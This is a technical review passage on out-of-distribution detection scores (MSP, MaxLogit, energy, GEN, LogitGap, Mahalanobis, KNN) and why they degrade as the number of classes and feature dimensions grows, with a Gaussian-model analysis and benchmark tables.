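The energy score depends on every logit, so it also grows with the number of classes. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, write it as an expansion that holds when the logits lie close together:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) \approx \log C + \bar f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(f(x)),$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the average of the image's logits and $\operatorname{Var}(f(x))$ is their variance. The first term is 2.30 for 10 classes and 6.91 for 1,000. It is the same for every image, so it cannot change the ranking.

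However, the same sum reduces the effect of a single high logit. For example, a familiar image might have one logit at 8 and the rest at 0, while one unknown image has all its logits at 0 and another has all its logits at 1.5.

| Image | Energy, 10 classes | Energy, 1,000 classes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Familiar, one logit at 8 | 8.00 | 8.29 |
| Unknown, all logits at 0 | 2.30 | 6.91 |
| Unknown, all logits at 1.5 | 3.80 | 8.41 |

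With 1,000 classes, a small rise in every logit is enough to make the energy score rank an unknown image as more familiar than the familiar one. MaxLogit would still rank them correctly, with 8 for the familiar image and 1.5 for the unknown one. MSP would too, because raising all logits equally doesn't change it. Ordinary training doesn't prevent such shifts, since the usual classification loss depends only on the differences between logits.

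In practice, the sum's effect on detection depends on whether familiar or unknown images tend to have higher logits across all classes. The supplement to *GEN* (2023), a paper on another score for many classes, measures this effect on six ImageNet-1K classifiers. It computes the energy score from only the $M$ largest logits, with $M$ from 1 to 1,000. With $M=1$ this is MaxLogit, and with $M=1{,}000$ it is the ordinary energy score. For most classifiers, detection got worse as $M$ grew. The exception was ViT, a vision transformer, for which the full energy score was slightly better than MaxLogit.

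### Using only the most likely classes

In the dog example, the softmax probabilities still contain enough information to rank the two images correctly. For the dog image, five breeds have a probability of 0.20 each, and every other class has about 0.000009. For the unknown object, one class has 0.64 and every other class has about 0.00036, forty times as much as in the dog image. MSP doesn't capture this difference because it uses only the highest probability.

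Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, propose a score that takes account of the smaller probabilities. GEN stands for generalised entropy, and entropy here measures how far the classifier is from putting all its probability on one class. With the probabilities sorted from largest to smallest, $p_{(1)} \ge p_{(2)} \ge \dots$, the score is

$$S_{\text{GEN}}(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_{(j)}^{\gamma}\left(1-p_{(j)}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

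With the settings recommended for ImageNet-1K, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $M = 100$, the dog correctly scores higher (−33.9) than the unknown object (−45.6).

The small exponent makes GEN very sensitive to small probabilities. A class with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.87 to the sum, and a class with a probability of one in a million still adds 0.25. Nine hundred such unlikely classes would add 226 and outweigh the rest of the sum, so tiny random differences among them could change the ranking. This is very unlikely with ten classes, because at most nine can have such small probabilities. For large classifiers, Liu, Lochman and Zach therefore sum over only the 10% of classes with the highest probabilities.

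The scores were compared on six ImageNet-1K classifiers. The unknown images came from OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O, whose photographs were chosen because they mislead classifiers. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Classifier | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | GEN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BiT | 77.0% | 78.4% | 77.4% | 80.0% |
| DeiT | 79.4% | 76.8% | 72.8% | 84.6% |
| RepVGG | 78.0% | 77.5% | 76.3% | 81.3% |
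| ResNet-50-D | 78.0% | 75.5% | 71.3% | 82.8% |
| Swin | 87.6% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 91.5% |
| ViT | 89.3% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 94.3% |
| Average | 81.6% | 81.9% | 80.1% | 85.7% |

MaxLogit did worse than MSP on three of the six classifiers. Its tiny average advantage comes entirely from ViT, and MSP is slightly ahead over the other five. The finding by Hendrycks and colleagues that MaxLogit is better with many classes therefore doesn't hold for every network. All six classifiers have the same thousand classes, so the number of classes alone can't determine which score is better, and how the network was trained must matter too.

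GEN had a higher AUROC than MSP on all six, by four points on average. Its FPR95 on BiT was slightly worse, at 81.0% compared with 78.7% for MSP.

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply the same idea to logits. Their score, LogitGap, is the top logit minus the average of the next largest ones:

$$S_{\text{LogitGap}}(x) = f_{(1)}(x) - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N} f_{(j)}(x),$$

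where $f_{(j)}(x)$ is the $j$-th largest logit and $N$ is usually 20% of the number of classes. They argue that most classes in a long list have nothing to do with a given image, so their logits only add noise. On ImageNet-100, LogitGap did worse when $N$ was very small or very large, and was fairly stable when it covered 20% to 50% of the classes.

On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the choice of score hardly affected AUROC. Liang, Hou and colleagues report 89.8% for MSP, 89.9% for MaxLogit, 90.0% for energy, 90.3% for GEN and 90.6% for LogitGap. GEN led MSP by half a point with ten classes, compared with four points in the tests on ImageNet-1K. FPR95 varied more, with MaxLogit accepting 48% of the unknown images and MSP 37%.

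### The newer scores still decline

Liang, Hou and colleagues also compared how quickly each score deteriorates as classes are added. They used one CLIP model with 100 ImageNet classes and then with all 1,000, and tested both setups on NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD. For CLIP, MSP is usually computed as maximum concept matching (MCM), which applies a softmax to the similarities between the image and the class names. The table gives average AUROC.

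| Score | 100 classes | 1,000 classes | Decline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MCM | 90.4% | 77.2% | 13.2 points |
| MaxLogit | 90.1% | 77.0% | 13.1 points |
| Energy | 89.1% | 74.8% | 14.3 points |
| LogitGap | 91.4% | 79.2% | 12.2 points |

MaxLogit's performance fell as much as the softmax score's, so using logits does not avoid the effect of adding classes. LogitGap performed best at both class counts, but it reduced the decline by only about one point. As in other experiments of this kind, the 900 added classes also introduced new kinds of object that the unknown images might resemble.

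LogitGap's false positive rate is provably no higher than MCM's if the softmax temperature, a constant that divides the logits, is above $2(C-1)$, which is 1,998 for 1,000 classes. De la Jara and colleagues show that a softmax at a very high temperature ranks images almost exactly by the top logit minus the average logit, which is LogitGap without the cut-off. This guarantee therefore covers a case where the two scores nearly coincide, so the measured improvement is better evidence for LogitGap than the guarantee is.

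De la Jara and colleagues describe these scores in terms of level, which is the top logit, and sharpness, which is the top logit minus the average. MaxLogit measures level, while MCM measures sharpness because CLIP's raw similarities differ so little that even a temperature of 1 counts as high. The energy score of those raw similarities is little more than their average, and on ImageNet-1K it had an AUROC of 42.7%, worse than chance. Liang, Hou and colleagues got much better results from energy with the same kind of model, probably because they scaled the similarities up first.

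De la Jara and colleagues drew random subsets of the ImageNet classes eight times and tested each subset on the same unknown images. MaxLogit fell further behind MCM as the number of classes grew. Chance matches alone can't explain this, since they raise the top logit in both scores. A more likely reason is that some images match any text better than others do. Subtracting each image's average logit removes this difference, and the average estimates it better over a thousand varied class names than over a few.

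A long list of similar names can have the opposite effect. With the 200 bird species of CUB-200 as the known classes, MaxLogit had an FPR95 of about 2% and MCM about 23%. A photograph of a bird matches all 200 names fairly well, so subtracting the average score discards the evidence that it shows a bird. Hendrycks and colleagues had this case in mind, where a familiar image has many plausible labels. On ImageNet-200, which has as many classes but more varied ones, MCM did better than MaxLogit.

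Because neither quantity is enough, De la Jara and colleagues combine them. Their method converts the original score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among familiar images and keeps the lowest of the three. An image must look normal in all three respects to be accepted. The method also uses the image's separate patches, and needs a sample of unlabelled familiar images but no unknown ones. These are the FPR95 figures on OpenOOD v1.5 with CLIP:

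| Known classes | MCM | MaxLogit | LogitGap | MCM, combined | MaxLogit, combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 14.5% | 26.5% | 11.5% | 11.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.4% | 61.5% | 88.0% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | 32.2% | 45.7% | 29.2% | 28.9% | 30.2% |
| ImageNet-1K | 60.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% | 53.9% | 54.3% |

The choice of starting score hardly matters after combination. But going from 200 to 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the same unknown images, still raises FPR95 by about 25 points, compared with 28 points for plain MCM. Better formulas use the logits more effectively at any number of classes, but most of the decline remains.

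### Not knowing the label and not knowing the image

*Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that no formula based on logits can solve the problem, because logit scores measure uncertainty about the label rather than whether the image is OOD. A model can be uncertain about a familiar photograph that has several reasonable labels, and confident about an unknown object that fits one label very well.

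The longer version of the paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tests both cases. Human annotators had found more than one known object in many ImageNet-1K photographs. Logit scores separated these photographs from the unknown images of ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. In the other case, the scores did no better than chance on the "striped" images in Textures. Across 14 ImageNet-1K classifiers and several sets of unknown images, the logit scores accepted more than 60% of the unknown images on average.

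Detection gets harder with more classes partly because uncertainty about the label becomes a less reliable sign that an image is unfamiliar. With ten distinct classes, a familiar image seldom has two reasonable labels, so uncertainty is a fairly good sign. With a thousand classes, it is common among familiar images too. *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) similarly reports that existing detectors struggle to separate misclassified familiar images from unknown ones, and calls this an overlooked limitation.

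This failure can also occur with few classes. The longer paper also tests a language model that sorts pairs of sentences into three classes: the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The model classified 96.3% of familiar pairs correctly, but logit scores accepted over 92% of the pairs from each of two other datasets. One of them, SNLI, uses different sentences for the same three-way task, so accepting its pairs may be reasonable. The other, QNLI, is a fairer test because it pairs questions with possible answers.

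Giving the classifier an extra class for everything unknown can help, but that class may miss objects unlike anything in training. The longer paper tested this with a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice. Huang and Li's grouped softmax also uses "others" classes and has the same problem.

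One reply to the argument is that a score can be useful without measuring the right quantity, which is all that Hendrycks and Gimpel claimed for MSP. The objection also applies less directly to MaxLogit, which can stay high when several labels fit, as in the dog example. It may do so less reliably in real networks, since the longer paper found higher uncertainty on images with several labels across a variety of scores.

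Some of the evidence may also come from faulty test images. For example, the "striped" pictures in Textures include the zebra that Bitterwolf and colleagues found. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports an extreme case from another benchmark, where the unknown images included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper presents its finding as complementary to that of Li and colleagues because both show a gap between ordinary detectors and one that has seen examples of the unknown images.

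## A Gaussian model in which both effects can be calculated

Changing one dimension at a time is hard in a trained network, but in an artificial model the number of classes and the number of features can be set separately and their effects calculated. Morteza and Li built such a model in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* and found that detection gets worse as either number grows. The calculations below confirm both effects but give different reasons for them than Morteza and Li do. They also show that the harm from extra features depends on the choice of score.

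### Clouds around orthogonal means

Every input in the model is a point with $d$ coordinates, which can stand for a network's features or for raw pixels. Each of the $k$ known classes is a round Gaussian cloud. A point from class $i$ is

$$x = \mu_i + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d),$$

which means the class mean $\mu_i$ plus independent noise with a variance of 1 in every coordinate. All the means lie at distance $r$ from the origin and at right angles to one another. With three classes in three dimensions, they would lie on the three axes. Unknown points form one more cloud of the same shape, centred on the origin, so its centre is equally far from every class.

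Morteza and Li propose a score for this setting called GEM (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement). With unit noise it is

$$S_{\text{GEM}}(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2\right).$$

Apart from a constant, this is the log probability density of the known data. It is also nearly the Mahalanobis score, because the term for the nearest mean usually dominates the sum. GEM exceeds minus half the squared distance to that mean by at most $\log k$, which is 4.6 for 100 classes. On real networks, the two scores perform almost identically. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the average FPR95 was 57.03% for GEM, 57.01% for Mahalanobis and 73.60% for the energy score. With CIFAR-10, energy did better than both, at 33.01% against about 37%.

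The simulations use the true means and covariance, so no errors come from training or a shortage of data. Morteza and Li first varied $r$ and found that FPR95 fell as the clouds moved apart. They then fixed $r = 10$ and raised $d$ from 100 to 1,000, and FPR95 rose. It also rose when they kept $d$ at 512 and increased the number of classes from 10 to 100.

### Why extra dimensions hurt

The squared distance from a familiar point to its own class mean is the sum of $d$ squared noise terms. Each squared term has an average of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum has an average of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. For an unknown point, the squared distance to any one class mean has an average of $d + r^2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d+4r^2}$, which is close to $\sqrt{2d}$ when $d$ is large.

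The average gap between the two is therefore $r^2$ at every $d$, while the noise grows with $d$. Their ratio is

$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{r^2}{\sqrt{2d}}.$$

With $r = 10$, this is 7.1 at $d = 100$ and only 0.7 at $d = 10{,}000$, where the two sets of distances mostly overlap.

As $d$ grows, an unknown point's average squared distance to each class mean grows at the same rate as a familiar point's average squared distance to its own mean. Detection gets worse because both distances vary more. Morteza and Li instead conclude that the detector may mistake unknown points for familiar ones because unknown points move away from the origin as $d$ grows, but this movement does not bring them closer to the class means.

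The calculation also depends on keeping $r$ fixed. In the simulations, each class mean has $d/k$ non-zero coordinates of equal size. With ten classes, that is 10 coordinates of 3.16 at $d = 100$ and 100 coordinates of 1 at $d = 1{,}000$. Increasing $d$ therefore adds noise while spreading the same total signal over more coordinates.

Extra features in a real network might add new information. If each one separates known from unknown points as well as the existing features do, $r^2$ grows in proportion to $d$. The table compares the signal-to-noise ratio in the two cases.

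| Dimensions | $r^2$ fixed at 100 | $r^2$ equal to $d/10$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 7.1 |

Detection improves with dimension in the right-hand column as quickly as it deteriorates in the middle one. It stays the same when $r^2$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. For example, going from the 512 features of a ResNet-18 to the 2,048 of a ResNet-50 doubles the noise, so $r^2$ would also have to double to keep detection at the same level.

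*DOD* (Lee and Jeon, 2025) proves a more general result. Its outlier score compares each point's pattern of distances to all the other points with the typical pattern. If the squared difference between the average outlier and the average ordinary point grows in proportion to the dimension, the probability that the score separates the two groups perfectly approaches one. The data need not be Gaussian, but the coordinates must not depend too strongly on one another. High dimension therefore harms detection when the new dimensions add noise faster than signal, but it is not harmful in itself.

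### Why extra classes hurt

So far the calculation has compared an unknown point with one given class mean, but a detector compares it with the nearest of $k$ means. An unknown point is pure noise $\varepsilon$, and its squared distance to class $j$ is

$$\lVert \varepsilon-\mu_j\rVert^2 = \lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2 + r^2 - 2rZ_j,$$

where $Z_j$ is the length of $\varepsilon$ along the direction of $\mu_j$. Because the class means are at right angles, $Z_1, \dots, Z_k$ are independent standard normal numbers. The nearest class is the one with the largest $Z_j$. If $m_k$ is the expected value of that largest number, the average gap between unknown and familiar points shrinks from $r^2$ to

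$$r^2 - 2r\,m_k.$$

At $r = 10$, a familiar point's nearest mean is practically always its own, so extra classes hardly change its distance.

Like the largest of many random logits, $m_k$ rises slowly with the number of classes, from about 1.5 for ten to 3.2 for a thousand. With $r = 10$, the gap therefore falls from about 69 for ten classes to 50 for a hundred and 35 for a thousand.

Combining this gap with the noise gives an approximate AUROC for the Mahalanobis score, and the AUROC for GEM should be almost identical. Two cells of the table are empty because the class means can only be at right angles to each other if there are at least as many dimensions as classes.

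| Classes | $d = 100$ | $d = 512$ | $d = 1{,}000$ | $d = 10{,}000$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | over 99% | 98% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | over 99% | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| 100 | over 99% | 87% | 79% | 60% |
| 1,000 | – | – | 71% | 57% |

With ten classes and 512 dimensions as the starting point, multiplying the number of classes by ten degrades detection about as much as doubling the number of dimensions. At 512 dimensions, FPR95 rises from about a third with ten classes to more than half with a hundred, which matches the direction of the published simulations.

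The formula also explains why Morteza and Li found that the difference between 10 and 100 classes shrank as they moved the clouds apart. The loss from extra classes grows like $r$, but the signal grows like $r^2$. When the clouds are close together, the loss can cancel the signal. At $r = 5$ with 100 classes, $r^2$ and $2rm_k$ are both about 25. An unknown point is then about as close to its nearest class mean as a familiar point is to its own, and the Mahalanobis score does no better than guessing at any dimension.

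The unknown cloud is equally far from every class mean, so the effect does not come from unknown classes resembling known ones. In a real dataset, similar pairs such as fur seals and sea lions would add to it.

### What the published proof establishes

Morteza and Li support the class effect with a proof, which they call Proposition 2. They drop the logarithm from GEM and define $D$ as the average of the resulting score over familiar points minus its average over unknown points. A large $D$ is supposed to mean good detection. The proposition states that

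$$D = A_0 - A_r + (k-1)\left(A_{\sqrt{2}r} - A_r\right).$$

Here $A_\gamma$ is the average of $\exp(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-\nu\rVert^2)$ when $x$ is drawn from a unit Gaussian centred at distance $\gamma$ from $\nu$. A familiar point contributes $A_0$ for its own class and $A_{\sqrt{2}r}$ for each of the other $k-1$, since two class means are $\sqrt{2}r$ apart. An unknown point contributes $A_r$ for each of the $k$ classes. Because $A_\gamma$ falls as $\gamma$ grows, the last bracket is negative and $D$ decreases as classes are added.

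The algebra is correct, but the decrease is far too small to explain the simulations. A standard Gaussian integral gives $A_\gamma = 2^{-d/2}e^{-\gamma^2/4}$, and so

$$D = 2^{-d/2}\left[1 - e^{-r^2/4} - (k-1)\left(e^{-r^2/4} - e^{-r^2/2}\right)\right].$$

At $r = 10$, $e^{-r^2/4}$ is about $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$, so going from 10 to 100 classes lowers $D$ by about one part in a billion, while the false positive rate rises by tens of percentage points. The class term matters only when the clouds overlap heavily, as at $r = 2$, where each additional class subtracts 0.23 from the bracket.

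$D$ does not capture the dimension effect either. The factor $2^{-d/2}$ shrinks $D$ as $d$ grows, but it multiplies the familiar and unknown averages equally, and rescaling every score by the same factor does not change how a detector ranks the points.

$D$ is a poor measure of detection because it compares averages of exponentials, which depend almost entirely on extremely rare points. At $d = 512$, a familiar point's squared distance to its class mean averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. But the average of the exponentiated score comes mostly from points with a squared distance near 256, eight standard deviations below average. A detector will almost never encounter such points, so its error rate depends on points at typical distances.

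The paper's Theorem 1, which bounds the scores for any arrangement of class means, has a similar limitation. It bounds $D$ by half the sum of the distances between the class means and the unknown mean. At $r = 10$ this bound is $5k$, although $D$ cannot exceed $k$ by definition. The theorem also bounds the average score of unknown points, but in the simulated settings this bound is also looser than the trivial limit of $k$. The theorem does show that unknown scores approach zero as the clouds move very far apart at a fixed dimension. The evidence for the decline at $r = 10$ comes from the simulations and the distance calculation above.

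### A score that avoids the extra noise

Morteza and Li prove that GEM is equivalent to thresholding the density of the known data, which they call the ideal classifier. That is the best rule if unknown points are spread evenly over the whole space. In their model, though, the unknown points form a cloud at the origin. When both distributions are known, a classical result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma says that the best score is the ratio of their densities. In this model the ratio is

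$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp\left(\mu_j^\top x - \tfrac{1}{2}r^2\right).$$

The term $\lVert x\rVert^2$, which contains the noise from all $d$ coordinates, appears in both densities and cancels. Only the $k$ projections onto the class means remain, so $d$ no longer matters.

The exponents $\mu_j^\top x - \tfrac{1}{2}r^2$ are also the logits of an optimal linear classifier for these classes, so the logarithm of the ratio is the ordinary energy score minus the constant $\log k$. Morteza and Li use the same logits as an example of an energy score that does not match the density of the known data. In their simulated setting, this mismatch makes energy the better detector. At $r = 10$, a familiar point has a projection of about 10 onto its own class direction, while an unknown point's largest projection among 100 classes averages 2.5. Both vary by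 about 1 or less, so detection would be almost perfect at $d = 100$ and at $d = 10{,}000$.

Adding classes still makes detection worse with MaxLogit, which is almost the same as energy here. At $r = 5$, its FPR95 is about 0.4% with 10 classes, 4% with 100 and 22% with 1,000. The Mahalanobis score was already at chance with 100 classes. In this model, extra dimensions worsen detection only for scores that include their noise, but extra classes worsen it even for the best possible score.

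The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole from the distance to a class. This removes much of the same noise, and we can compute it without knowing where the unknown points are. Directions in which the classes do not differ contribute about equally to both distances, so their contributions nearly cancel. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, write the score as the logarithm of a density ratio in which a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data replaces the unknown distribution.

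*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) tested this with simulated Gaussian data in which only one coordinate separated known from unknown points. The plain Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 83.13%, and the relative version 100%. A similar pattern appeared in a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unknown images. The unknown images were clearly farther away than the known ones along the 120 directions with the largest variance, and about equally far along the rest. Subtracting the background raised AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08%.

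The benefit of the relative score depends on how the network learned its features. On the same pair of datasets, a vision transformer with only its original pretraining had an AUROC of 67.19% with the plain score and 79.91% with the relative one. After further training on CIFAR-100, the figures were 94.42% and 93.09%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the extra training made most of the features informative, which left little noise to remove. The network design did not change, so the length of the feature vector cannot explain the difference in results.

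However, ignoring directions that do not separate the known classes is risky. If unknown images differ from all the training images along such a direction, the logits in the Gaussian model do not change, but the Mahalanobis distance grows. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) gives evidence that this happens in real networks. A version of the score without the directions of largest variance, which carry most of the information about class, still detected unknown images effectively.

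Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) help reconcile these findings in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*. They recomputed the score for several networks using only some of the directions, with ImageNet-1K as the known classes. Some networks came close to their best FPR95 with only a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of them. One vision transformer did best using mainly the directions of lowest variance. Whether a feature adds signal or noise therefore depends on the network, not just on the number of features.

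A closer fit to the known data does not guarantee better detection either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a test with the same kind of Gaussian mixture, fitted to the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. Gradually replacing the estimated covariance with the identity matrix worsened the mixture's fit to held-out familiar images but steadily raised AUROC on ImageNet-OOD.

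### How real features differ from the model

The model's arrangement of class means is fairly realistic for networks after long training, which often approach a state called neural collapse. *MahaVar* (2026) describes this state. The class means become equally distant from their common centre, and their directions from it spread as far apart as possible. For 100 classes, the angle between any two of these directions is 90.6 degrees, almost the right angle in the model.

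Neural collapse also shrinks the spread within each class towards zero, whereas the model keeps it fixed. If the unknown cloud shrank in the same way, this would be equivalent to increasing $r$, and detection should improve. But *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls the features of each class closer together, made detection worse, possibly because it also pulls unknown images towards the known classes. The model cannot represent this effect because it fixes the unknown cloud at the origin.

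*NECO* (2023) partly supports the position of that cloud. It finds that the average feature vector of unknown images tends to become orthogonal to every class mean during training. If the class means are equally long, this average is equally far from all of them, as the model assumes. However, the average need not be at the origin, and it gives little information about individual images. Fur seals, for example, can lie close to the sea lion class even if the average over all unknown images is equally far from every class.

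The assumption of round clouds with identical noise is much less realistic. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined a SwinV2-B transformer with 1,024 features. The lengths of its feature vectors varied widely, both within and between classes, whereas Gaussian features would give vectors within a class nearly the same length. Extreme values were also far more common than under a Gaussian distribution.

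This variation affects detection directly. In the SwinV2-B network, images with short feature vectors tended to get a small Mahalanobis distance whether they were familiar or not, so the detector missed the unknown ones. The FPR95 on NINCO was 58.2% for SwinV2-B and 31.3% for a vision transformer whose feature lengths were much closer to the Gaussian prediction, even though the second network was slightly less accurate as a classifier.

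The classes also differ in shape. Linderman and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes in the features of a vision transformer. The differences were larger than random sampling would produce if every class had the same true covariance. Departures like these weaken the claim that GEM matches the density. *ConjNorm* (2024) gives a toy example in which GEM closely follows the true density of two Gaussian clouds but deviates from it when the data include a skewed Gamma distribution.

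Variation in scale can also change how fast the noise in squared distances grows with dimension. Suppose the noise of each familiar image is multiplied by a random factor that typically varies by 5% from image to image. Squared distances then vary by about 10%. At $d = 1{,}000$, this source alone gives them a standard deviation of 100, compared with 45 in the original model. Because this variation grows in proportion to $d$ rather than $\sqrt{d}$, adding features as informative as the old ones would eventually stop improving detection, though it would not make detection worse. The theorem of Lee and Jeon does not cover this case, because the shared factor makes all the coordinates depend on one another.

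## Distance scores in high-dimensional feature spaces

In the Gaussian model, extra features harm a distance score only when they add noise faster than signal. Only experiments can show whether the features of a real network do this. Researchers often blame the "curse of dimensionality", a loose name for several ways that distances become less informative as dimensions are added. The usual concerns are that all distances become alike, which would hurt the KNN score, and that a large covariance matrix takes too many images to estimate, which would hurt the Mahalanobis score. Simulations show both effects clearly, but most of the evidence from trained networks points to other causes.

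### When all distances become alike

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved in 1999 that a point's nearest neighbour can end up almost as far away as its farthest. Let $D$ be the distance from a query point to a random data point. If the spread of $D$ becomes negligible relative to its average as dimensions are added,

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{D}{\mathbb{E}[D]}\right) \to 0, \qquad \text{then} \qquad \frac{D_{\max}-D_{\min}}{D_{\min}} \to 0.$$

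Points spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1 meet this condition. With 50,000 points in two dimensions, the farthest is hundreds of times as far from a typical query as the nearest. In 2,048 dimensions, the nearest is about 17.5 away and the farthest about 19.4, a difference of 11%. Beyer and colleagues found that the effect can appear with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions, in both real and synthetic data.

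The condition can hold even when the coordinates are dependent, but it fails for data in well-separated clusters. Suppose every coordinate has noise with a variance of 1 and the means of two classes differ by 2 in every coordinate. The squared distance between two points averages $2d$ within a class and $6d$ across classes. Points in the other class are about 1.7 times as far away as points in the same class, whether $d$ is 10 or 10,000. If the means differ in only a few coordinates, the ratio approaches 1 as $d$ grows.

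Detection can still work when distances concentrate. A search engine has to find the nearest of 50,000 nearly equidistant points, but an OOD detector only has to determine whether the distance to the $k$-th neighbour is unusually large. In the 2,048-dimensional cube, distances vary by little more than 1%, so an unknown point whose distances were all 5% longer would stand out clearly. Concentration is a problem for detection only if unknown images are little or no farther away than familiar ones.

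The number of coordinates can also be misleading. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, argue that most difficulties with high-dimensional data depend on its intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of features needed to describe how the data vary. One way to measure it is to count neighbours within two radii $r_1$ and $r_2$ of a point:

$$\text{intrinsic dimension} = \frac{\ln(n_2/n_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}.$$

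If doubling the radius around a point captures four times as many neighbours, the dimension at that point is 2, and if it captures 1,024 times as many, the dimension is 10. The dimension usually varies from one part of a dataset to another. On more than 800 datasets, a detector that corrects for this variation outperformed three standard ones, including KNN, especially when the variation was large.

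A network's features usually occupy only part of the feature space. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2020) examined the 512 final features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The training images' features varied along only 85 independent directions, and 29 of those held 99.5% of the variance.

### A neighbourhood that fills the space

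Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, illustrate the problem with 50,000 random points in a 2,048-dimensional cube. A smaller cube that holds ten of them must have a volume of 10/50,000, so the length $\ell$ of its sides satisfies $\ell^{2048} = 0.0002$. That gives $\ell = 0.9958$. A "neighbourhood" of ten points therefore covers almost the whole range of every feature. The same calculation for other dimensions gives:

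| Dimensions | Side of a cube that holds 10 of 50,000 points |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.43 |
| 29 | 0.75 |
| 85 | 0.90 |
| 342 | 0.975 |
| 2,048 | 0.996 |

Real features are not uniform, because training pulls images of the same class together, many features are correlated, and a few directions hold most of the variance. Low dimension alone would not make neighbourhoods local, since the table shows that even 29 uniform dimensions give a cube with sides of 0.75. Clustering matters more, because a photograph of a goldfish can have many close neighbours when other goldfish photographs produce similar features, even if the rest of the space is empty.

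Ghosal and colleagues also prove a theorem about the KNN score. They treat the distance $r_k(z)$ to the $k$-th neighbour as an estimate of the density of familiar images at $z$. With $N$ training images and a ball of volume $V(r_k(z))$, the estimate is

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k-1}{N\,V(r_k(z))}.$$

Let $\Delta(m)$ be the true difference in average density between the familiar and unknown regions of an $m$-dimensional feature space, and $\hat\Delta(m)$ the difference in the estimates. Then

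$$\hat\Delta(m) \ge \Delta(m) - O\left(\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{1/m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right).$$

The term $(k/N)^{1/m}$ equals the side of the cube, so it approaches 1 as $m$ grows. More data barely reduces it, because with 85 features, halving it would take $2^{85}$ times as many training images.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the estimated gap, so a larger error term weakens the guarantee but doesn't show that detection gets worse. The term is nearly at its maximum for every network in common use. With $k=10$ and $N=50{,}000$, it is 0.98 for the 512 features of a ResNet-18 and 0.996 for the 2,048 of a ResNet-50, so it gives no reason to expect a large difference between them. The true gap $\Delta(m)$ can change much more, and it may grow with $m$ if the extra features carry information about unknown images. Ghosal and colleagues therefore expect an intermediate dimension to work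 best.

### Training on part of the feature vector

Subspace Nearest Neighbor (SNN), a proposed remedy, changes how the network learns. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of all the features, but SNN adds up only the $s$ largest terms. If the terms for a class are 3, 2, 0.5 and −1, the ordinary logit is 4.5, while SNN with $s=2$ gives 5. The selected features can differ from class to class and from image to image. After training, an ordinary KNN detector runs on the network's features.

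With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and a DenseNet with 342 features, SNN had an average FPR95 of 31.25%, compared with 47.21% for KNN. Classification accuracy rose from 75.14% to 75.59%. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, FPR95 fell from 18.50% to 14.99% on far-OOD images and from 58.34% to 50.10% on CIFAR-100 images, which are near-OOD.

Ghosal and colleagues tried keeping between 5% and 75% of the features. Every setting beat ordinary KNN, and 25%, about 85 features, worked best. Performance deteriorated at 5%, or about 17 features. This is the pattern they expected, but it would also appear if some features were simply more useful than others. A further experiment helps to separate the two explanations, because it keeps the subset at 25% and changes only how the network selects it:

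| Features used for each class | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 47.21% | 85.27% |
| Random quarter | 42.21% | 84.97% |
| Least relevant quarter | 63.96% | 80.82% |
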